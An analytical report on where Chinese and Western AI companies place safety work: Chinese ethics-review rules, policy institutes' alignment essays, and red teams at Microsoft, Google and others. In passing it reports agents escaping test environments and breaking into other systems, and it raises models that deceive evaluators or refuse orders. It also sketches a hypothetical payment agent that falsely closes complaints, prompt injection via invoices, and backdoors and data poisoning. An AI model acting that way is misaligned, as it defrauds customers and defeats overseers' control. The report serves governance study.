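A company could accept all of this and still defend its priorities, because fraud, stolen data and automated hacking already have victims. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone that many experts at the Shanghai conference feared that threats and misuse were developing faster than society's defences. The think tank that put loss of control fairly low on its list also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

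Concordia's DeepSeek test partly supports this position. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target alone. It also had limited ability to copy or improve itself. For such a model, a malicious user is probably the more urgent problem. Security staff can also see within weeks whether a new filter works, whereas a researcher may study deception for a year without knowing whether the results apply to the next model.

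The argument gets weaker as models become better at acting alone. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) discusses recent agents that escaped test environments and broke into other systems, so harm that begins with a model is no longer only a forecast. Downloaded models are a problem for both sides of the debate because people can run them without guardrails, leaving training as the only way to make a model refuse a criminal or accept a shutdown.

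Because fraud and hacking already cause harm, companies have good reason to spend most of their safety budgets on defending against attackers, but not all. A company can use a missed scam to improve its fraud filter. But tests for hidden abilities in models take years to become reliable, and a company that waits for a confirmed case before developing them may find the first one in a model it can't recall.

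## Ethics committees inside the companies

Chinese rules require an internal ethics committee to review certain science and technology projects. The committee includes lawyers and ethicists, and it considers a project's risks before anything has gone wrong. Unlike fraud analysts and hackers, it doesn't have to look for an attacker, so it could in principle catch harm that nobody intends. Whether it does depends on 2023 rules that cover all of science, 2026 rules for AI alone, and how each company applies them.

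### The 2023 measures

The Ministry of Science and Technology wrote the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) with nine other bodies, and they took effect on 1 December 2023. Much of the text is clearly meant for biologists and doctors, with passages on laboratory animals and informed consent, but it also lists AI, alongside medicine and the life sciences, as a field that needs oversight.

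A company, university or hospital that works in these fields must set up a committee if its research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics. The measures don't define "sensitive", which leaves a company some room to decide. The committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in the technology, people trained in ethics or law, members of different genders, and people from outside the organisation. They serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. The company has to provide the staff, offices and money, and make sure the committee works independently of it.

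Projects need a review if they experiment on people or animals, use personal data, or might endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The project's leader assesses the risks and applies for review. The committee normally meets with at least five members present, and a decision needs two-thirds of their votes. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes, send it back for changes and a second review, or reject it. An applicant who objects can appeal, but only to the same committee. After approval, the committee checks the project at least once a year and can suspend or end it. Two members can review a project if its risks are no greater than those of daily life.

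Seven kinds of research also need a second review by outside experts. Four are biological or medical, such as altering human germ cells. The other three concern AI:

- systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

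A chatbot with millions of users could easily belong to the second group. The provincial authority or the responsible ministry appoints a panel of at least five experts, and two-thirds of the whole panel must agree. Nobody can sit on a panel that re-examines their own committee's work.

A company violates the measures if it starts a project without approval, forges documents, goes beyond what the committee approved or obstructs a review. The penalties are vague because the measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws. The measures also make the company primarily responsible for investigating its own violations.

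### What the 2026 measures add

The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued separate measures for AI, dated 20 March 2026. The measures took effect that day, according to the Chinese text reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026), but the public learned of them only at the start of April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) has a full English translation.

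Committees must now include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They examine human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. The fairness review covers "algorithmic exploitation", which Geopolitechs links to ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms. A company without a capable committee can send its projects to an outside service centre for review.

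The final text differs in several ways from the August 2025 draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025):

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a committee | Organisations with the "necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that need one under the 2023 measures |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected application |
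| Privacy | Not a separate criterion | One of six criteria |
| Service centres | No rule on conflicts of interest | May not do both reviews of the same project |
| Laws named for penalties | One | Four, including the Cybersecurity Law |

Geopolitechs concludes that every company developing AI now needs a committee. This is probably an overstatement, because the final text refers back to the 2023 measures, which require a committee only if a company's research is sensitive. The distinction hardly matters for Alibaba or Tencent, but it might for a start-up.

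The most surprising change is the removal of misuse and abuse from the risk assessment, since the companies' security staff know those dangers best. One possible reason is that other rules already cover them. The change leaves the committee to assess what a system does when people use it as intended, which security units tend to neglect.

The measures cover control of AI systems only briefly. The committee examines whether a model stays robust in open environments and extreme situations, whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. These questions are sensible for a self-driving taxi but less suited to loss of control, because the measures give users the power to intervene and don't cover whether the developer could still correct or stop the model. They also don't mention models that deceive their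 evaluators or refuse orders, which TC260 added to its own risk framework only in version 3.0, in September 2026. A committee could use TC260's list, but the measures don't require it to.

Much of the system is still unfinished. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that CAICT and another standards institute plan to write the supporting standards, including one on the skills reviewers need. CAICT may also set up a service centre. In May the industry ministry started a pilot programme in provinces with national AI zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Its tasks include guiding organisations to set up committees, so evidently some still had none. An explanation of the measures in China Electronics News also attributes the slow start to companies' lack of technical methods,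 standards and tools for governing AI ethics.

### An agent that can move money

Suppose a payment company wants its chatbot to send up to 2,000 yuan at a time without asking the customer to confirm each payment.

The 2026 measures cover projects that pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Losing customers' money isn't on that list, but the company would probably need a review anyway, because it trains the agent on customers' payment records and the 2023 measures cover research that uses personal data.

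The project's leader applies to the committee with a plan that explains how the algorithm works, where the data comes from, how the team will test the agent and who will use it. The application also includes a risk assessment, a plan for monitoring and emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the rules. The draft would also have required the leader to consider risks such as a fraudster hiding payment instructions in an invoice. The final text requires an assessment only of the risks of the expected application, so the leader could omit this risk, though a careful committee would ask about it.

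The committee next chooses a procedure. The company might argue that paying bills carries an everyday risk, which would let two members decide. If either has doubts or they disagree, the project goes to a full meeting.

At the meeting, the controllability criterion raises practical questions, such as whether a customer can cancel a transfer after the agent has sent it and who can freeze every copy of the agent at two in the morning. The accountability criterion may be even more useful, since the developer has to keep logs that make each stage traceable. A reviewer could use these logs to catch an agent that falsely closes complaints, but only if the team had run a trial and the reviewer thought to check. The measures don't require the committee to run its own tests.

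Outside advisers can speak at the meeting but not vote. If only five members attend, the project needs four votes. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, reject it, or require revision and a new review. Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", which would let the team skip the second review, but the Chinese text requires one. The project leader has three working days to object to the decision, and if her reasons are good enough, the committee must decide again within seven.

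Outside experts may then need to re-examine the project, depending on the meaning of *anquan*. The list of projects for re-examination includes highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with *anquan* or health risks. Both English translations use "safety", which suggests bodily harm and would exclude a payment agent. If the word also covers the security of people's property, the agent belongs on the list. The measures don't make clear which meaning applies, so the company would have to ask the provincial authority.

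If the agent is on the list, the authority appoints a panel, which has another 30 days to judge whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The two reviews together could take about 60 days, a long time for a company like Alibaba that has released major models less than three months apart.

A company does not need outside experts to re-examine a project if the project already requires registration or approval under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and those procedures cover ethics. This avoids duplication, but a public chatbot, which must register with the internet regulator, could skip the expert review while a less prominent system has to undergo it. Financial regulators can also make special rules for their industry, which would take priority.

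Once the agent is running, the leader must report any change in its risks. The committee checks the agent at least once a year, or about every six months if it is on the list. If the company raised the limit from 2,000 to 50,000 yuan, that would probably count as a significant change and require a new review.

### Alibaba's committee

Alibaba announced its technology ethics committee in 2022, before the 2023 measures. The central government published general opinions on science ethics the same year, which may have encouraged the company to act early.

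Cheng Li, then Alibaba's chief technology officer, headed its ethics committee and wanted it to become a "gatekeeper for tech innovation", according to *Alibaba's CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an interview on Alizila, the company's news site. Seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy were to join staff from the research division DAMO Academy and the legal and compliance teams. The interview doesn't mention the security department among the members, though its list ends with "others".

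Cheng's main example of an ethical problem was a shopping algorithm. If a search engine ranks products by how often people click and buy, established sellers get more visitors, make more sales and rise higher still. Alibaba responded with a special section for new products and a model that predicts which small merchants' goods might sell well. This example is closer to alignment research than most of what the security units publish, because the unwanted result comes from the system doing what its designers rewarded, not from an attack.

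In March 2025 the chief technology officer still chaired the committee and also led a working group on technology ethics that reported to managers responsible for sustainability. By then the individual businesses had taken over most of the reviewing. Alibaba says that Taobao and Tmall, the cloud company, the international shopping business, the office app DingTalk and the browser Quark have their own review arrangements. They use a checklist that covers compliance, informed consent, transparency and fairness, and sort projects by risk.

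The outside experts' position has become less clear. In 2022 they were to "join the committee", but the later report describes an "external advisory team" that offers strategic guidance. Under the 2023 measures, outside experts can vote only if they sit on the committee. Alibaba may have both outside committee members and a separate advisory team, or the experts may have lost their vote.

Ethics and security also overlap in Alibaba's account. The ethics chapter of its 2025 report covers red teaming and a programme that invites outsiders to attack its models. It also describes S-Eval, a tool built with Zhejiang University that generates attack prompts and adapts them as models change. These methods come from security, though Alibaba doesn't specify who runs the work.

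According to the same report, security experts at Alibaba Cloud join a new product at the start and can veto its design. The privacy team must also approve a new app feature before it can launch. Alibaba describes no comparable veto for the ethics committee, though the committee presumably has one, because Chinese law allows it to reject a project.

### Tencent, Baidu, Ant and 360

Tencent assigns AI ethics to engineers on its AI Technology Committee, which is made up of the heads of AI teams from each business group, according to its annual environmental, social and governance report, *2025年环境、社会及管治报告* (2026). The committee also writes guidelines for AI applications, evaluates performance, and oversees working groups on trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms. The report doesn't give the committee's founding date or name its chair.

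Tencent's ethics committee and its Security Technology Committee are both part of a larger Technology Committee. The security committee meets monthly and can take serious matters to a group of senior executives who decide on information security. Tencent describes no such route for the ethics committee.

A committee of AI team heads wouldn't meet the 2023 requirements, which call for ethicists or lawyers and for members from outside the company. Tencent may have registered a separate committee that its report doesn't mention, or the AI Technology Committee may have more members than the report describes.

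Before launch, several departments at Tencent jointly review a model's safety and regulatory compliance. Technical, security, operations and legal staff also examine its algorithms together. This is the best public evidence that Tencent's security staff take part in decisions about models, but it doesn't show whether they can block a model or whether they come from Zhuque or another lab. Tencent uses AI in more than 700 business settings, far too many for the heads of its AI teams to discuss one by one, so most reviews must happen at lower levels.

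The rules also apply to Baidu, Ant and 360. All three develop models that could influence public opinion, so each should have a registered committee or send its projects to an outside reviewer. That is an inference from the law, which doesn't specify who chairs such a committee or how many of its members come from the security department.

### Have the committees stopped anything?

In their accounts of AI governance, neither Alibaba nor Tencent describes a model that an ethics committee stopped, delayed or changed. This is only weak evidence that no committee has done so, because the 2023 measures require committees to publish their procedures but not their decisions, and a company has little reason to advertise a product it abandoned. Alibaba's checklist could also have led to many small changes that nobody outside the company would notice.

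The best reason to take the committees seriously is that they can intervene early. Companies must register public services with the internet regulator, but they don't have to register a powerful model kept for their own engineers. Ethics review covers research and development, so a committee could examine that model before it had any customers. The committee can suspend the work, and the chair of Alibaba's committee is senior enough to enforce a suspension. A lawyer or philosopher on a committee might also ask why the payment bot closes complaints so quickly, when a fraud analyst would see nothing suspicious.

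The people who judge a project mostly work for the company that wants to launch it. The chair of Alibaba's ethics committee is in charge of technology, so he would have to rule against his own side of the business to reject a project. The company funds the committee and investigates its own violations, and it may avoid review by outside experts by registering the product. Some of the disclosure also seems to be for investors. Federated Hermes, an asset manager, began pressing Tencent in January 2019 to include AI ethics in its next environmental, social and governance report. A company can satisfy such a request by describing a committee, even if the committee never rejects anything, just as it can sign a voluntary safety commitment without changing who does its safety work.

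For now the sceptics have the better case, because the companies have published principles, checklists and training courses but no difficult decisions. The government could test this without new powers. Companies must report on their committees' work by 31 March each year, and every approved project on the expert list goes into a national register. If the ministry published the total numbers of rejections and suspensions, even without company names, outsiders could see whether the committees ever turn projects down.

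## The companies' policy research institutes

Fu Hongyu, the head researcher of Alibaba's ethics committee, also works at AliResearch, the company's policy institute. Tencent has a similar institute, Tencent Research Institute. Both publish on technology, the economy and regulation, and they discuss alignment and loss of control far more readily than the companies' security staff do.

Si Xiao, a Tencent vice-president, heads Tencent Research Institute. AI safety is a small part of the institute's work. Its *2024大模型十大趋势* (2024), a forecast of ten trends in large models, has chapters on computing clusters, companion chatbots, video games and humanoid robots, and only the last chapter is about alignment.

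Fu directs AliResearch's AI Governance Center and Data Economy Center, according to a University of Hong Kong profile. Yuan Yuan was director of the whole institute when Liu covered Alibaba's governance report in December 2024. Fu connects the ethics committee to the people who write about regulation, but that doesn't show that the committee follows the institute's advice.

At Ant, security staff write this sort of report themselves. Ant Security Lab worked with an institute under the Ministry of Public Security and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on a 2024 white paper about assessing large models, according to AntTech's *2024 Generative Large Model Security Assessment White Paper Released* (2024). The three organizations reviewed nearly 20 models and sorted the risks into ethics, technical security and content security. Baidu's white paper on large models also came from its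 security unit. Ant, Baidu and 360 may each also have policy researchers who work on AI.

### Three texts compared

Cao Jianfeng wrote the alignment chapter in Tencent's forecast. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"), a draft for comment from the summer of 2024, is by Gu Dengchen and colleagues at Alibaba and Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance. The most recent text is a 2026 essay by Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent Research Institute. Its AI-generated English translation is titled *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept*.

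| Subject | Tencent's forecast | Gu and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Essential for today's products and for future general AI | Not a separate topic | A pseudo-concept |
| Loss of control | A catastrophic risk that worries scientists | The result of technical defects, possibly catastrophic | A distraction from present risks |
| Dangerous misuse | Deepfakes, briefly | Military misuse and terrorism | Not discussed |
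| Open-weight release | Favoured as good for safety | Favoured, without weighing the risks | Not discussed |
| Main foreign sources | OpenAI and Anthropic | UN bodies, Stanford, American standards | Western philosophers, news about American companies |
| Request | Support for alignment work, with standards and guidelines | A UN scientific panel and no premature regulation | Public deliberation and disclosure of alignment budgets |

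### Tencent: American alignment, Chinese security

Cao presents alignment as both a selling point and a condition for keeping control of more powerful AI. The chapter compares OpenAI's training on human preferences with Anthropic's method, in which a model scores its own answers against written principles. According to Cao, OpenAI's training made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer prohibited requests. Cao also describes both companies' plans to test new models for catastrophic risks and hold back any that exceeded a threshold.

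Cao's examples for Tencent's own model, Hunyuan, are quite different. All four are security work: safety tests of prompts, mock attacks by a "blue army", protection of source code, and defences against infrastructure flaws. Tencent also trains its models to favour answers people prefer, so the list probably reflects who supplied the examples rather than everything Tencent does.

The examples apparently came from the institute's *大模型安全与伦理研究报告2024* ("Large Model Security and Ethics Research Report 2024"), published that January. Besides Zhuque Lab and the Hunyuan team, ChinAI lists a school at Tsinghua and a Zhejiang University laboratory as co-authors. Security staff therefore helped write the institute's main report on the subject. The institute published the later forecast with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other Tencent units, but not with any of Tencent's security labs.

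The January report combined the alignment and cybersecurity traditions. Alignment was prominent enough in it that Ding (2024) titled a newsletter issue *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment*. But the report also highlighted OWASP's list of language-model vulnerabilities, as Ding later noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Anderson's (2024) news summary, *Tencent Report*, mentions protecting source code and development environments alongside alignment with human values.

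### Wang's case against alignment

Wang used to defend work on alignment. In an article about two years earlier, he had argued for patience with its difficulties, but he now thinks the concept has failed. He has three objections:

- *Values conflict.* Wang follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality and other ultimate values can't be measured on one scale. Training on people's scores forces them onto one anyway.
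- *Nobody speaks for humanity.* A few American companies choose what "fair" or "harmless" means on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Wang calls this "value ghostwriting".
- *Influence runs both ways.* AI also changes the people it is supposed to copy. Wang cites an MIT Media Lab study of 4,200 users whose ideas of good writing converged over 18 months towards the mild, balanced style of AI models.

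He concludes that alignment is mostly "theatre", much like airport checks that reassure passengers without stopping terrorists.

His evidence is hard to check because he identifies the studies only by institution and date. One of them reportedly found that alignment training lowered the performance of Claude and GPT models by 8.3% to 14.7% on reasoning, planning and creative tasks. Some loss of performance is plausible, but it doesn't mean the training is only for show. Alibaba's Oyster model got worse at common-sense questions after safety training, but it also became safer.

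A bigger problem is that Wang's objections concern the choice of values, whereas much of alignment research concerns whether a model does what its developers intend. People don't have to rank liberty against equality to agree that the payment bot should stop marking disputed payments as settled. Even a society that settled all its moral disagreements would need a way to train the bot properly and check whether the training had worked.

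Wang asks a good question about who chooses the values. His examples of ghostwriting are all American, but the question applies at least as well to China, where state content rules determine many of the values a chatbot must express.

### Alibaba and Tsinghua: a catastrophic risk and a plea for patience

Gu and colleagues trace loss of control to technical defects in how people develop, deploy or use AI, and they worry most about models connected to cars and robots. They write that until people understand these models, the consequences of losing control may be impossible to predict or trace, and could be catastrophic. They note that some experts want to draw a red line at AI systems that start to deceive, but they leave the line's definition and enforcement to future research.

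Their advice to governments is much more relaxed. They recommend flexible rules and warn that people may treat possible risks as present ones, which would lead to excessive regulation. They conclude that unknown risks come from development and only development can solve them, so failing to develop is the greatest risk. In the Chinese text, they also call it the greatest lack of *anquan*.

Gu and colleagues cite the poor understanding of how models work both as a reason to fear them and as a reason to delay strict rules. Delay makes sense for a chatbot that writes bad advertising, because a regulator can correct the rules after seeing the harm, but less sense for the catastrophic failures they describe, which may be irreversible.

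The paper's reference list has 20 entries, 18 of them in Chinese. One of the two English entries is a *Science* article on extreme AI risks by the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan and others. The footnotes cite more foreign material, including Stanford's annual AI Index, American opinion polls and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST.

Some of the paper's proposals would help Alibaba directly. Gu and colleagues want fair access to foreign markets, easier movement of data across borders, and mutual recognition of test results. They also want the market to allocate computing power, which they say Alibaba Cloud and others have made cheaper. A boxed case study promotes Alibaba's models. The paper lists nobody from a security lab among its authors or reviewers.

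### Safety as a public good

Fu's reports include *AI Security as A Global Public Good*. In economics, a public good is something that everybody can benefit from and nobody uses up. If Ant discovers a new kind of jailbreak and publishes a defence, Tencent can copy it for free and Ant still has it. Companies therefore tend to spend too little on such work, which is an argument for public funding and sharing results.

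The idea isn't unique to Alibaba. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from several countries, including Brian Tse of Concordia AI. AliResearch and Tencent Research Institute also helped start the West Bund Dialogue, a Shanghai forum on AI safety. Its founding statement calls for safety resources that are global public goods and cannot be misused.

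ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models, defends open release by calling open source the best way to raise overall safety and make AI safety a public good. Its report draws on a survey with more than 10,000 usable responses and on interviews with winners of a developer contest. People who already build with open models are likely to approve of them.

Yuan Xiaohui makes a similar case in the open-source chapter of Tencent's forecast, arguing that openness lets engineers, lawyers and ethicists examine a model together. This is true, and it also lets outsiders find faults that the developer missed. But the chapter doesn't deal with people who download a model and train away its safeguards, even though the next chapter calls alignment the basis of a model's safety.

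Publishing a test or a repair also differs from publishing the model itself. In its 2025 report, CAICT warned that open-source communities make misuse easier. It cited KawaiiGPT, a black-market tool that people could install from the code-sharing site GitHub in under five minutes. The example doesn't show that KawaiiGPT did much damage, and Ding, who translated part of the report, adds that one analysis found such tools technically underwhelming.

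### Routes to policymakers

The best-documented route is through Fu, who co-wrote an expert draft of a Chinese AI law. Fu is also a researcher at a Tsinghua centre that helped to found the West Bund Dialogue, and leads major projects for the National Social Science Fund. Expert drafts are proposals by scholars, not government bills, and Gu and colleagues counted two by 2024. A later revision of one draft added protection for whistleblowers and extended ethics reviews, according to AI Safety in China. It is uncertain whether Fu, an Alibaba employee, worked on that version. If so, Fu helped to write rules that would constrain Alibaba.

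The West Bund Dialogue also gives the two institutes access to officials. Its founders include Shanghai AI Laboratory and the government of Shanghai's Xuhui district, and it promises regular discussions between officials, companies and scholars. Its founding statement mentions no policy that resulted from the Dialogue.

The companies had a smaller part in the World Internet Conference's report on global AI governance, which China Daily (2025) covered that November. Zeng, Wang and colleagues list 14 writers for the report, all from research bodies or the conference itself. The experts and contributors include two people from Alibaba Cloud and two from Tencent. The list gives only their employers, so they may not work for the policy institutes. Nobody from Ant, Baidu or 360 is listed.

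The effect of such texts is easy to overestimate. In 2024 Gu and colleagues asked for a UN panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, and the General Assembly has since decided to create an independent scientific panel. That decision is not evidence of Alibaba's influence, because Gu and colleagues proposed building the panel on a UN advisory body that was already preparing recommendations on AI governance.

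Si published *Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice* (2024) in an academic journal, the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, in a section on giving companies the main role in innovation. The article uses Hunyuan as its main example and describes Tencent's technical breakthroughs, so it also served as publicity.

Other departments seem to handle technical standards. Alibaba Cloud, for example, helped draft TC260's guide to AI applications and wrote a report on large-model safety with CAICT and more than thirty other organisations. The report focuses on hallucination, prompt injection and the way AI makes cyberattacks easier for amateurs. CAICT is central to China's AI standards and safety tests, as Concordia AI points out, so the companies' security concerns have a more direct path into official tests than the institutes' essays on alignment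 do.

There is little sign that the essays affected CAICT's safety tests. In April 2024 its benchmark tested models for power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but Ding found that the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination. There is no evidence that either institute influenced this change or CAICT's later addition of frontier risks.

### Lobbying or research?

The Alibaba–Tsinghua paper is the closest to lobbying. It describes a potentially catastrophic risk, then recommends almost exactly the policies that a large cloud company with customers abroad would want. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong. Mutual recognition of tests, for example, could save Alibaba money and let regulators compare results. But the paper never weighs the harm that open models might do, and Alibaba has invested heavily in them.

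Wang's essay is harder to interpret. If alignment is only for show, a company has a good excuse not to pay for it, and Wang criticises Tencent's American rivals by name but not Tencent. The translator, Zilan Qian, wonders whether the complaint about lost performance reflects a particularly Chinese worry, because the staff, money and computing power that alignment requires are scarcer in China.

Wang also wants companies to disclose their alignment budgets, computing power and results on terms comparable to those for product divisions. He says any document that claims to represent human values should name its authors and explain how they settle conflicts. Tencent, his employer, would have to disclose more to comply, since it hasn't said publicly who does Hunyuan's safety training.

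The disagreement over alignment inside Tencent's institute also counts against the idea that the institute simply lobbies for the company. In 2024 it published Cao's argument that large models have to go through alignment, and two years later one of its senior researchers called alignment a pseudo-concept. If Tencent used the institute only to promote an agreed position, it would probably have blocked one of these statements.

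## Where Western companies and other Chinese developers put AI safety

Security staff also test AI models at some Western companies, where Chinese registration rules can't be the reason. In the best-documented case, Microsoft's AI Red Team started out attacking machine-learning systems as hackers would, and now also looks for unintended harm. This supports the idea that companies give such work to security staff partly because the skills overlap. But Microsoft's security staff share the work with a large governance programme, and Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also employ alignment researchers.

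### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar writes in an SC Media column that he founded the team in 2018, while CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) puts the launch in 2019. The team grew out of earlier red teaming at the company. At first it concentrated on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the same three goals Ant later used to design its guardrail for agents.

Siva Kumar told CSO Online that with GPT-4, the attacks his team had developed for earlier systems no longer worked, so it had to rebuild its tools. The team used to imitate state-sponsored hackers, but curious amateurs turned out to be good at finding jailbreaks, so it now also imitates what its members call "a teenager with a potty mouth". It has hired a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist.

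Testing a language model takes more repetition than ordinary security testing because the same attack might succeed only once in 100 attempts. At that rate, if the attempts are independent, a tester who makes 100 of them has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing the attack succeed at least once. Reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts.

Some security specialists outside Microsoft also worry about failures that involve no attacker. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne gave CSO Online the example of an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. A customer relied on the policy, and the airline ended up in court. The payment bot's false closures are the same kind of failure.

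Microsoft's team has moved some way towards such problems. Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios* discusses loss of control among other concerns, and Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* adds alignment failures. Siva Kumar told Susanna Ray, who wrote a feature for Microsoft, that security, responsible AI and AI safety are "different facets of the same coin". In Chinese, the word *anquan* could cover all three.

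Microsoft's red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Siva Kumar says the team tests every flagship version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. But Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, so the team can't have attacked most of them itself. Product teams do their own assessments, and the red team concentrates on new or high-impact technology.

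The team's publications still lean towards security. It offers guides and an open Microsoft framework for automating attacks on generative AI. With researchers from Microsoft Defender, it has written for Microsoft's security blog about poisoned data that makes coding agents run an attacker's code. Giorgio Severi, a member of the team, has presented research on finding backdoors in open-weight models, listed in Microsoft's *Giorgio Severi posts*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, so this work is about hidden behaviour, as research on deception is, although here somebody planted the behaviour.

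In July 2026 the team announced gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The money is unrestricted, so the labs can choose questions outside the team's own threat models. Most of the topics Microsoft describes are familiar, such as how attackers can manipulate AI systems and how AI can help defenders.

### Who decides on a release at Microsoft

Microsoft's AI Red Team is separate from its conventional red team, although the two increasingly work together on agents. It is less clear whom the AI Red Team reports to. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface* reports that the whole security business now answers to an executive named Gallot. The AI Red Team probably belongs to that business, since it publishes on the company's security blog.

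Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes a different process for deciding whether to release the company's own most advanced models. Staff first test general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering during and after a model's initial training, after its later training and again before deployment. If the results suggest dangerous abilities, a deeper assessment rates the model as low, medium, high or critical risk. Microsoft must then reduce a high or critical rating to medium or low.

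The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough. The red team can therefore supply evidence against a launch without having to block it. The executives still work for the company that wants to sell the model, but they can draw on advice from outside the team that built it.

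Microsoft's framework is weakest on loss of control, which the company added in February 2026 as one of five dangers it tracks. The framework defines each risk level for chemical and biological weapons but not for loss of control, because Microsoft is still researching how to test for it and how much risk to accept. Executives can stop a model that might escape control, but they have no agreed measurement for deciding when to do so.

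Microsoft's framework also makes securing models its "first priority", with measures such as encryption and limits on who can access a model's weights. Like the measures in Baidu's white paper, these protect a model from theft but don't correct one that has learned the wrong goal.

### Google, Meta and Nvidia

Google also has an AI Red Team that carries out complex technical attacks on AI systems, according to SecurityWeek. Alignment research is done separately at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) places DeepMind among the three companies with the most substantial records of research on extreme risks. DeepMind's safety framework now covers misalignment and the use of models inside the company. However, the institute's reviewers could not tell which internal body could stop a deployment that senior executives wanted.

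In its answers to the institute's survey, Meta named an AI security team and a team within MSL, its superintelligence lab, that handles preparedness, red teaming and alignment. Meta therefore puts red teaming with alignment, whereas Microsoft's red team comes from security. The reviewers criticised Meta's framework for giving the board no power over deployment decisions.

Nvidia also has a dedicated AI red team. CSO Online mentions it in an article that treats AI red teaming as a specialty within cybersecurity, so the team is probably comparable to Microsoft's and to Tencent's Zhuque Lab. The article does not establish whom Nvidia's team reports to or whether it can delay a product.

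### ByteDance, Zhipu and DeepSeek

In August 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, rather than placing the work in a security lab or fraud department. It has the same rank as Seed, which develops ByteDance's models, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The department grew out of a global data team formed in 2023. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The source is a short TechNode report that cites the Chinese site IT Home, so this is weaker evidence than an announcement by ByteDance.

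Most of the tasks in that report concern data. The staff find and clean training material, generate synthetic examples, set standards and check quality. This work can make a model safer, because removing fraud scripts from the training material, for example, makes the model less likely to write them. But it is also a normal part of training any good model, and the report describes no tests of a finished model.

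The department ranks equally with Seed, the team that trains ByteDance's models, while Zhuque and Ant's security lab may not have equal rank with their companies' model teams. Wang can therefore challenge Seed as an equal over a data set that seems dangerous, but whether Wang can win such a dispute is not public. The alignment department that ByteDance announced two months later will sit inside Seed, so the company is separating data safety from alignment research.

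Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, reported in the institute's 2026 survey that it has a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who work on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and an online safety controller. Zhipu classed this work as immediate product safety. It has no security business that could take on these tasks, but its centre does much the same work as the security units at Ant and Baidu.

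Zhipu's preparations for emergencies are more impressive. It reported that it could return every deployed model to an earlier version within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported a full emergency drill, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. The institute didn't verify these answers. The measures would help staff stop a misbehaving model if someone noticed the problem.

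DeepSeek is the hardest to place. It has no large security division, so the people who build its models most likely do its safety work, but this is an inference.

### Three arrangements

These companies follow three broad patterns. In some, security staff do nearly all the safety work that outsiders can see. Others have a security team and a separate team that works on alignment or model safety. In the rest, safety staff belong to the organisation that trains the models and did not come from an older security department.

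| Company | Where the visible safety work sits | Who studies the model's own goals | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Security | No team named | Company documents |
| Baidu | Security | No team named | Company white paper |
| Ant Group | Security | No team named | Company documents |
| 360 | Security | No team named | Inference from its trade |
| Alibaba | Security team beside model team | No team named | Company papers and outside reports |
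| Microsoft | Security team beside governance staff | Red team tests for loss of control | Company documents and outside reports |
| Google | Security team beside alignment researchers | Google DeepMind | Outside reports |
| Meta | Security team beside alignment team | Team in its superintelligence lab | Survey answer |
| ByteDance | Data and safety department beside alignment unit | New unit in Seed | Outside reports |
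| OpenAI | Model developer | Alignment team | Survey answer |
| Anthropic | Model developer | Alignment and interpretability teams | Survey answer |
| Zhipu | Model developer | No team named | Survey answer |
| DeepSeek | Model developer | Probably its model researchers | Inference |

Tencent and Ant fit the first pattern less neatly than the table shows, since their model teams probably do some safety training. Microsoft doesn't fit the second pattern neatly either, because the staff alongside its red team mainly set rules and review products.

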